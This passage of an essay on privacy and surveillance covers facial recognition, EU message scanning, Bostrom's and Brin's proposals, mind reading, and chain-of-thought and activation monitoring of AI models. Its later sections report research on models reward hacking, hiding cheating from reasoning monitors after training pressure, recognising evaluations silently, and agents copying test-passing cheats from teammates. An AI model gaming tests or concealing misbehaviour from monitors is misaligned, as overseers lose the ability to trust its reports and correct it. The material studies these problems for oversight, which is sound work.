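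Police who buy facial recognition may also hire more officers or censor more posts, so the software may not explain the whole effect. News reports also miss some protests. Even so, the study supports the claim that an opposition weakens when officials can see who belongs to it. It fits less well with the idea that surveillance makes a society stagnate, because the companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for private customers.

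### A seller that refused

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War fought over whether a supplier may refuse to help with surveillance that the law permits. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then announced that every federal agency would stop dealing with Anthropic and that military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it. It also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company.

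Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, sided with the company in a preliminary ruling on 26 March and set the designation aside on 27 August. The government had meanwhile made a second designation under a different law, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend it. At the end of August that case was still open, and observers expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

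Thayer (2026), defending the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't rely on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide what the military may do. But a department that dislikes the terms can choose not to buy the model, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

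The word "lawful" also covers a great deal. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* was about records that police demanded from Google, and may not protect people whose data a broker sells willingly. An agency could buy location records for millions of Americans, have a model read them all, and argue that no law forbids it. The rulings on Anthropic concern how the government treated a supplier, so they don't settle whether an agency may do this. A company can refuse to do the work, but that protects the public only until a competitor agrees to do it.

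### Scanning private messages in Europe

European governments have argued for years about whether companies should scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports on an interim law, adopted in July, that lets companies scan voluntarily. The law exempts end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

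Negotiators had not agreed on a permanent law by early December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine member states want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament insists that companies search only particular users, with a judge's permission, as Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

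In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that, according to a leak on 1 December, Ireland had proposed dropping the explicit protection for these messages while chairing the governments' side of the talks. German lawyers fear that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before they are encrypted. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the talks were due to end on 8 December. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning.

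The number of innocent people a scanner would flag depends mainly on what it looks for. To find known images, software turns each picture into a digital fingerprint (a hash) and compares it with a list of hashes from known images. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, makes at most one false match in 50 billion. New images are on no such list, so software has to judge what each picture shows. The organisation Thorn reports that its program can limit false alarms to 0.1 percent.

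That sounds accurate, but abuse images are very rare among ordinary messages. Microsoft identified about 26,000 in the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024, or 2.7 in a million. The share of a scanner's flags that are correct is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Here p is the share of items that are abusive, d is the share of abusive items that the scanner finds, and f is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a company scans a billion items and abuse is as common as Microsoft found (p = 0.0000027). Suppose also that the scanner finds 90 percent of the abusive items (d = 0.9) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones (f = 0.001). It then correctly flags about 2,430 items and wrongly flags about a million, so roughly one flag in 400 is correct. A tool with PhotoDNA's error rate would probably make no false matches in a billion items.

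The Commission's report treats a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent as equivalent to 99 percent precision, meaning that 99 percent of flags are correct. If the scanner finds 90 percent of abusive items, both figures can be true only where about one item in ten is abusive. That proportion may be realistic for a test collection or a suspect's hard drive, but not for everyone's messages.

The example may be too pessimistic. Microsoft's figure is a minimum, because companies that look for known images miss new ones. If abuse were ten times as common, about one flag in 42 would be correct. Some services also have much higher rates. Yubo, an app popular with teenagers, scans for new images and grooming, and its moderators took no action on 20 percent of flagged cases in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024. Most of its flags are therefore useful, either because such behaviour is common on Yubo or because the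 company flags only blatant cases.

A second scanner could also help. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, about 2,190 of the 3,190 items flagged by both would be abusive. In practice, if one scanner wrongly flags a photograph of a child in the bath, the other probably will too.

People could check the flagged pictures instead. At ten seconds each, a million pictures would take about 2,800 hours, which a large company can easily afford. But strangers would then see a million private pictures, including many that show other people's children, and this harm remains even if the reviewers clear every innocent person.

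Leaving messages unscanned can do harm too, by letting abuse go unreported. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, and the American clearinghouse that receives them blames the decline partly on encryption. Abuse probably did not fall by as much. However, the European Commission could not establish how many convictions resulted from companies' reports. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), companies that scan will have to publish their hits and false positives from February 2027, which should make the debate less speculative.

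### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes circumstances that might justify much more surveillance than this. Most inventions so far have been useful or have had mixed effects, but people can't know in advance what they will discover, and one day somebody might discover how to destroy a city with cheap materials and little skill. Few people would want to do it, but a few would be enough, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the damage. Bostrom therefore considers a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious.

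Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. Stopping 99 percent of them would still leave eight, so stopping them all would require nearly complete surveillance. But if the software wrongly suspected one innocent person in a thousand, officers would have to investigate about eight million innocent people to find the 800. That might be bearable if an investigation meant a polite visit, but not if it meant prison.

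Bostrom doesn't claim that such an invention is coming. If it did, governments might be able to control the laboratory equipment or ingredients it required and leave everyone else alone. His argument is hardest to answer when a weapon needs only things found in any kitchen. Even then, total surveillance has its own catastrophic risk, which he acknowledges, because a government that sees everything could become impossible to remove. His argument does show that how much privacy a society can safely allow depends on its technology, and in the world he fears, society could not survive with privacy.

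### Letting everyone watch everyone

The novelist David Brin thought the danger lay in who controlled the cameras. In his 1998 book, *The Transparent Society*, he accepted that cameras would spread and proposed letting everyone look through them and watch the police too. A later LessWrong essay of the same name takes the idea further. In the society it describes, biologists could notice if a colleague went to the laboratory at three in the morning to make a virus. Officials would find it hard to take bribes, and a country could prove to its neighbours that it was not planning an attack.

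One objection is that powerful people would exempt themselves. Even in the Oneida commune, the founder seldom faced criticism. One critic of the essay predicted that someone would implement the plan "exactly halfway", with national security as the excuse, and compared this to police body cameras that stop working at convenient moments. The essay's author replied that a society stuck halfway should undo the whole plan. But by then, the people who had kept their privacy would know everything about anyone trying to organise the reversal. Another reader sensibly concluded that supporters of transparency should begin with institutions, because institutions already watch people far more than people watch them.

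Equal access to information wouldn't make people equally powerful. Protesters can film the police, but the police still have guns. A company with vast computing power can also learn more from the same recordings than a citizen can. Cheap AI might narrow that gap by letting a local newspaper search every official's expenses.

Critics also worry that people would conform more in a perfectly transparent society, because a majority could punish even tiny departures from its views. The essay's author hopes they would conform less, since everyone would see how strange everyone else is. That may happen with habits that people can't or won't give up, but it is less likely with opinions and experiments, because people who expect punishment will abandon them before anyone can see how common they are. Observers then wouldn't learn how people would like to behave.

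Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends privacy on three grounds in *Why I support privacy* (2025). It lets people live freely, without constantly worrying how others will judge them. It sustains order, because institutions such as elections depend on people being unable to prove certain things to outsiders. It helps progress, because people will share more data if doing so doesn't expose them. For instance, researchers could compute a result from medical records without anyone reading them.

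The argument from order is the best supported of the three, since Chile's secret ballot reduced landlords' power over their workers. It also poses a problem for Brin, even if officials are honest. If everyone could watch everyone, a landlord could see how his tenants voted, and seeing his vote would not help them. The argument from progress depends more on the technology. If the tools for computing on hidden data are slow or hard to use, people will still have to choose between sharing and privacy.

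### Accepting, excluding or pretending not to know

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* assumes that much of what people now hide will become visible whether they like it or not, and considers how others should respond. They can accept what they learn. They can exclude people because of it, as a boys' school might expel its gay pupils. Or they can pretend not to know, as the American military did with gay soldiers under its "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy.

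The essay supports accepting harmless differences, and argues that greater visibility helped gay people by showing how ordinary most of them were. It also supports letting an underground railway use facial recognition to ban its worst-behaved passengers. It supports pretence least, but accepts that anti-discrimination law depends on it. A lender can usually work out an applicant's race from other facts, but has to act as though it couldn't. Politely ignoring race isn't enough, because a score built from individually permissible facts can act as a proxy for it. Statisticians have developed methods to detect and remove that effect.

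Acceptance is the most attractive response to an exposed secret, but the person exposed can't choose how others respond. The history of gay rights only partly supports the idea that exposure brings acceptance. Many gay people could decide whom to tell and when, and could wait until they had friends who would stand by them. A program that identified every gay person in 1950 would have given employers and the police a list of names. Acceptance can also be temporary. As one reader objected, an opinion that is respectable now may be taboo in 15 years, and the record of it will still exist.

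The essay also recommends changing laws to match what people actually do before machines start enforcing them. If everybody drives 20 miles an hour above the speed limit, automatic tracking would catch nearly every driver. This is Popitz's problem of what happens when everyone is found out. In James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*, society responds to this problem by offering an amnesty for past crimes when a perfect lie detector arrives. An amnesty would prevent a flood of old cases but not new ones, so legislators would still have to decide which rules they want enforced.

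### Reading thoughts

So far, nobody has been able to inspect another person's thoughts. But a company called Conduit is collecting recordings of brain activity to translate thoughts into text, which could help people who have lost the use of their hands. In 2026, people on LessWrong debated whether anyone should build this technology.

Opponents of mind reading argue that it would most help rulers who govern without consent. A dictator gains far more from checking loyalty than friends working on a project they enjoy, because he can deal with only so many rebels at once. Rebellions succeed when people discover that many others share their doubts, and mind reading would let him find the doubters before they found one another. His generals might take a short, routine loyalty test each morning. Mind reading would also catch decent people who serve a cruel government while quietly obstructing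 it, such as Oskar Schindler, who saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis by repeatedly lying to officials.

Supporters reply that voters could use the same technology to test whether candidates for high office mean what they say, and that it could also free innocent prisoners and solve old murders. The benefit to prisoners is more convincing than the benefit to voters, because an innocent person wants to take the test and needs it to settle only one question. Politicians have strong reasons to refuse. They could claim to be protecting state secrets, or use a device that their own staff had adjusted. People already in power would probably also decide who had to take the test and which questions it included. One sceptic pointed out that the public often fails to act even when it catches powerful people lying by ordinary means.

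The technology may be less useful to dictators than its opponents fear. A headset that learns to recognise words when someone concentrates on them may not work on a person who is trying to hide something. Opponents answer that a state would spend enormous sums to solve that problem, and could start from the data and equipment that well-meaning companies had produced. Their argument has force even if they aren't certain of this, because a dictatorship that could detect every doubt might last indefinitely.

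Some participants preferred machines that can test for only certain things. Testing whether a driver has been drinking is very different from testing whether he loves his country's leader, even if both tests read his brain.

### When only a machine reads

Posner argued that a computer program that sifts through people's messages doesn't invade their privacy, because it isn't sentient. In his view, the invasion begins when a person reads what the program has picked out. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* defines privacy as secrecy, which fits this view, because the program hasn't revealed a secret if nobody sees what it picked out.

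Posner is right about some programs. Spam filters have scanned most people's email for decades, and hardly anyone feels observed by them. If a filter keeps no copies and sends no reports, other people learn nothing from it.

But few of the systems in dispute work like that. If a program stores what it reads, someone can search it later, so the privacy of its subjects depends on who gains access. If it passes suspicious messages to a reviewer, a person will read some innocent people's messages. AI systems can also increasingly act by themselves. Suppose a lender's software reads a woman's messages, concludes that she is pregnant, and refuses her a loan, and no employee ever sees the messages or learns the reason. She has still suffered what she would have feared from a human reader. Posner himself recognises an interest in not having information used against oneself, and that interest covers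 her case.

Monitors that reveal only specified violations might therefore catch serious wrongdoing while preserving most of the benefits of privacy. A sniffer dog is a simple example. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that a dog's sniff at a suitcase in a public place was not a search, partly because it revealed only whether the suitcase contained illegal drugs. Hash matching works similarly. The European Commission says the technology "does not 'see' any material that does not match".

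A monitor of this kind could leave intact most of what people value in privacy. If it looked only for known images of child abuse, lovers could still write to each other in private, a student could try out a foolish theory and drop it without anyone else finding out, and a group could criticise the government. People would lose the leeway to break the rule the monitor enforces, but few would defend leeway to share those images. The loss would matter more for rules about speeding or small debts.

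Widening the list of violations can require a different kind of monitor. Software can find a known picture without interpreting anything else, but to find grooming it has to assess whole conversations. The European Commission describes grooming-detection tools as detecting patterns without being able to deduce what people are saying. A language model doing the same job would interpret the conversation itself, and its operator could use it to look for something else the next day. The EU's dispute over scanning for known images, new images and grooming is therefore partly about whether scanners should be able to interpret what they scan.

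People also have to believe that the monitor is as limited as its owners claim, or they will censor themselves anyway. Convincing them is hard even with hash matching, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. This protects the children in the images, but it also means that someone with the whole list of hashes could not tell whether a government had added a cartoon of its president.

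## Whether the case for privacy extends to AI systems

Companies that build AI systems monitor them closely. Many current models work through a task in writing before they answer, and developers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought of their reasoning model o3-mini during programming tasks. This method caught cheating far better than checking only o3-mini's actions and answers.

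Developers can also inspect the numbers a model computes while it works, which gives them more access to the model than any informer ever had to a person. A model therefore has almost no privacy from its developer. Whether that is a loss depends on which reasons for privacy apply to it.

### Whether a model has anything to lose

Privacy can benefit a model itself only if the model has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo with David Chalmers and others, argues that there is a realistic possibility that AI systems will have interests in the near future, either by becoming conscious or by becoming agents that pursue their own goals. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more sceptical because he suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. There is no accepted test for whether an AI system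 has interests.

One participant in the debate about reading human minds noticed that the case against it resembles a case against inspecting AI models, if models may soon matter morally. Yet few people think inspection conflicts with AI welfare. They could answer that mind reading would help dictators find dissidents, while inspecting models helps people find dangerous faults. But these are effects on people, so they don't show that inspection doesn't wrong the model.

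Even if a model had interests, privacy might not be one of them. A dog can suffer, but it doesn't seem to mind being watched while it sleeps. For privacy to matter to a model, it would need something more specific, such as relationships it cared about or a dislike of exposure.

### Four reasons for privacy, applied to a model

Fried and Rachels thought people need privacy so that they can share more with friends than with acquaintances. This argument applies to a model only if it has friendships that matter to it. But the model's users have a claim to privacy whether or not the model does, and reading its internal activity can expose information about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing that activity in words, which revealed traits of users, such as gender or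 occupation, that the model could infer from context. A woman who never told a chatbot what she does for a living might find her job in a monitor's report.

The argument from independent thought applies partly to AI systems. Reiman feared that people under constant observation would lose their inner lives. That would be a loss to a model only if it had an inner life that mattered to it. But the editor who penalised her reporters for clumsy first drafts got duller articles, and she would have the same problem if the reporters were machines. A developer who penalises strange or unpromising reasoning might likewise get a model that explores less, or one that writes down less of what it explores, and either would be bad for the people who rely on it.

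Protecting AI systems from unfair judgement has some value even if we don't assume they have interests. A model may describe a harmful option only to reject it, and a monitor that picked out that sentence would raise a false alarm. If the developer then withdrew a good model, its users would lose a useful tool. But closer reading may be a better remedy than privacy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used a program to flag cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Only 78 percent of its flags were correct in the first experiment. Other models checked every flag, and after Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4 percent were correct in the next six experiments. A machine can do this checking far more cheaply than a person could.

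The argument for letting a model conceal objectionable goals is the weakest. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a company's accounts would want to know if it planned to steal from them, and Posner's comparison with fraud fits this case well. A model working for a cruel government might do good by secretly obstructing it, as Schindler did. But people would then have to trust machines to deceive their operators only when the operators were in the wrong, with no way to check. They would have less to fear from a model that refused openly. Openness can also help machines deal with one another, since programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in situations where they otherwise would not.

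### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

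If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, and the suspicious features tracked real cheating, it would have taken 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them, but not that it caused the extra cheating, because a model may find more shortcuts during training anyway. The run was also small, and Google did not use it to build a product.

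The workers in the Chinese phone factory also performed for people who could punish them. In both cases the observer ended up with a tidier and less accurate picture. But the workers knew what they were hiding and why, while training may only have made certain words rarer in the model's reasoning, without anything like a decision to deceive. The factory's curtain also hid better ways of working, whereas hiding the reasoning of Google's model would have concealed more cheating. In the model's case, it helped to remove the penalty while researchers kept reading the reasoning.

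### Whether observation without penalty is enough

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in the blackmail debate that even fair judges distort the thoughts they reward or punish. His blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* gives a rule that would meet this objection, which is that AI developers should train a model only on its results and never on whatever they use to detect its misbehavior.

Developers can keep this promise more easily than an editor, who has to forget a bad draft she has already read, because they can build a training process that never scores the reasoning. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic has accidentally exposed models' reasoning to training pressure more than once. It warns that this can give a misleading picture of current models and that later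 models may partly inherit the effect. It adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading the chain of thought when it argues that its models are safe.

A penalty can also affect reasoning that it doesn't directly target. The experiments in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised small models for mentioning a certain form of cheating in their final answers. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, much as the blogger stopped noticing awkward feelings. The experiments used toy tasks, so they can't show how strong the effect is in large models. But they cast doubt on the idea that a developer can penalise a model's final answers without affecting its reasoning.

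Penalising a model's thoughts can help at first. In the OpenAI research, adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward made models more capable and better behaved when training pressure was low. Under strong pressure, according to Vaid's summary, models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. A developer who stopped at the first improvement might therefore think the method was safe.

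Reading a model's reasoning is also pointless if nobody ever acts on it. A developer who finds a plan to steal money has to respond, for example by withdrawing the model. But repeatedly retraining the model until its reasoning looks clean is another way of selecting for how the reasoning looks. A safer response is to correct whatever led to the plan, such as a test that rewards cheating, and then check the model's conduct separately.

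If a model has no interests, observing it without penalizing it for what is seen preserves nearly all the benefits of privacy, because the remaining benefits all come from honest reasoning and good work. People would lose more under the same conditions, because many of them, like participants in Lin's experiment, want to keep facts private even when disclosure has no consequences. If a model similarly disliked exposure, a promise not to punish it would not address that dislike.

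### Translating internal activity into text

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful only while the model does much of its reasoning in writing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

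Developers can look instead at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, translate these into words with two further copies of the model:

1. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt numbers close to the originals.

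A description that leaves out something important makes it harder for the second copy to rebuild the activation, so training favours informative descriptions. For example, if the original model has concluded that it is taking a test, a description that mentions this should make its activation easier to rebuild. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An examiner needs to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

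However, training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description might contain a plausible but wrong detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main examples with other methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

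With such tools, a model may not have even the privacy of thought that people still have. Here too, it matters whether developers only observe the model or also punish it for what they find, because training a model to satisfy these monitors could make the monitors less informative, as Google's penalty did to written reasoning.

### Cheating that agents copy from one another

Developers also decide how much their models see of each other. Vaid's 17 experiments with AI agents test something close to Popitz's idea that seeing violations weakens a rule. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The main experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

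Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. The record automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence that told agents how acceptance worked. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents who could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

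In one experiment, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent. This is a much larger effect than Diekmann and colleagues found when they told people how much others had lied about a die roll. It fits Popitz's theory, but it happened without the overloaded system of punishment he described.

Punishing an offender also did less to support the rule than Popitz would have expected. When Vaid added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the offender, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet of the agents who then saw those cheats, 34 percent cheated too.

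A likely reason is that the record showed agents how to cheat as well as what their team tolerated. Everyone already knows how to lie about a die roll, but an agent that couldn't pass a faulty test could learn a way to cheat from a teammate's code. Agents also copied the same cheat more often when the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid also looked for a signal of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed). The signal averaged 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after an unlabelled one. The margins of error overlap, so this only weakly supports the idea that acceptance registers as permission.

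In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat, much as Opp would expect of someone who firmly accepts a norm. But Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models, so this is not a settled difference between companies.

Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings but not others. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labeled "accepted", cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but no agent cheated on the next problem. All the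 tasks were programming problems in which honest work could not pass, so the rates may be much lower where honest work succeeds.

Popitz's remedy would keep agents from seeing one another's cheats. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading. This would require no privacy from the developer, who could still read everything, just as an employer can keep a disciplinary file without showing it to other staff. But agents also use the record to warn one another about a faulty test, and warnings helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one that the record already listed as accepted. Hiding too much of the record could hide those warnings along with the cheats.
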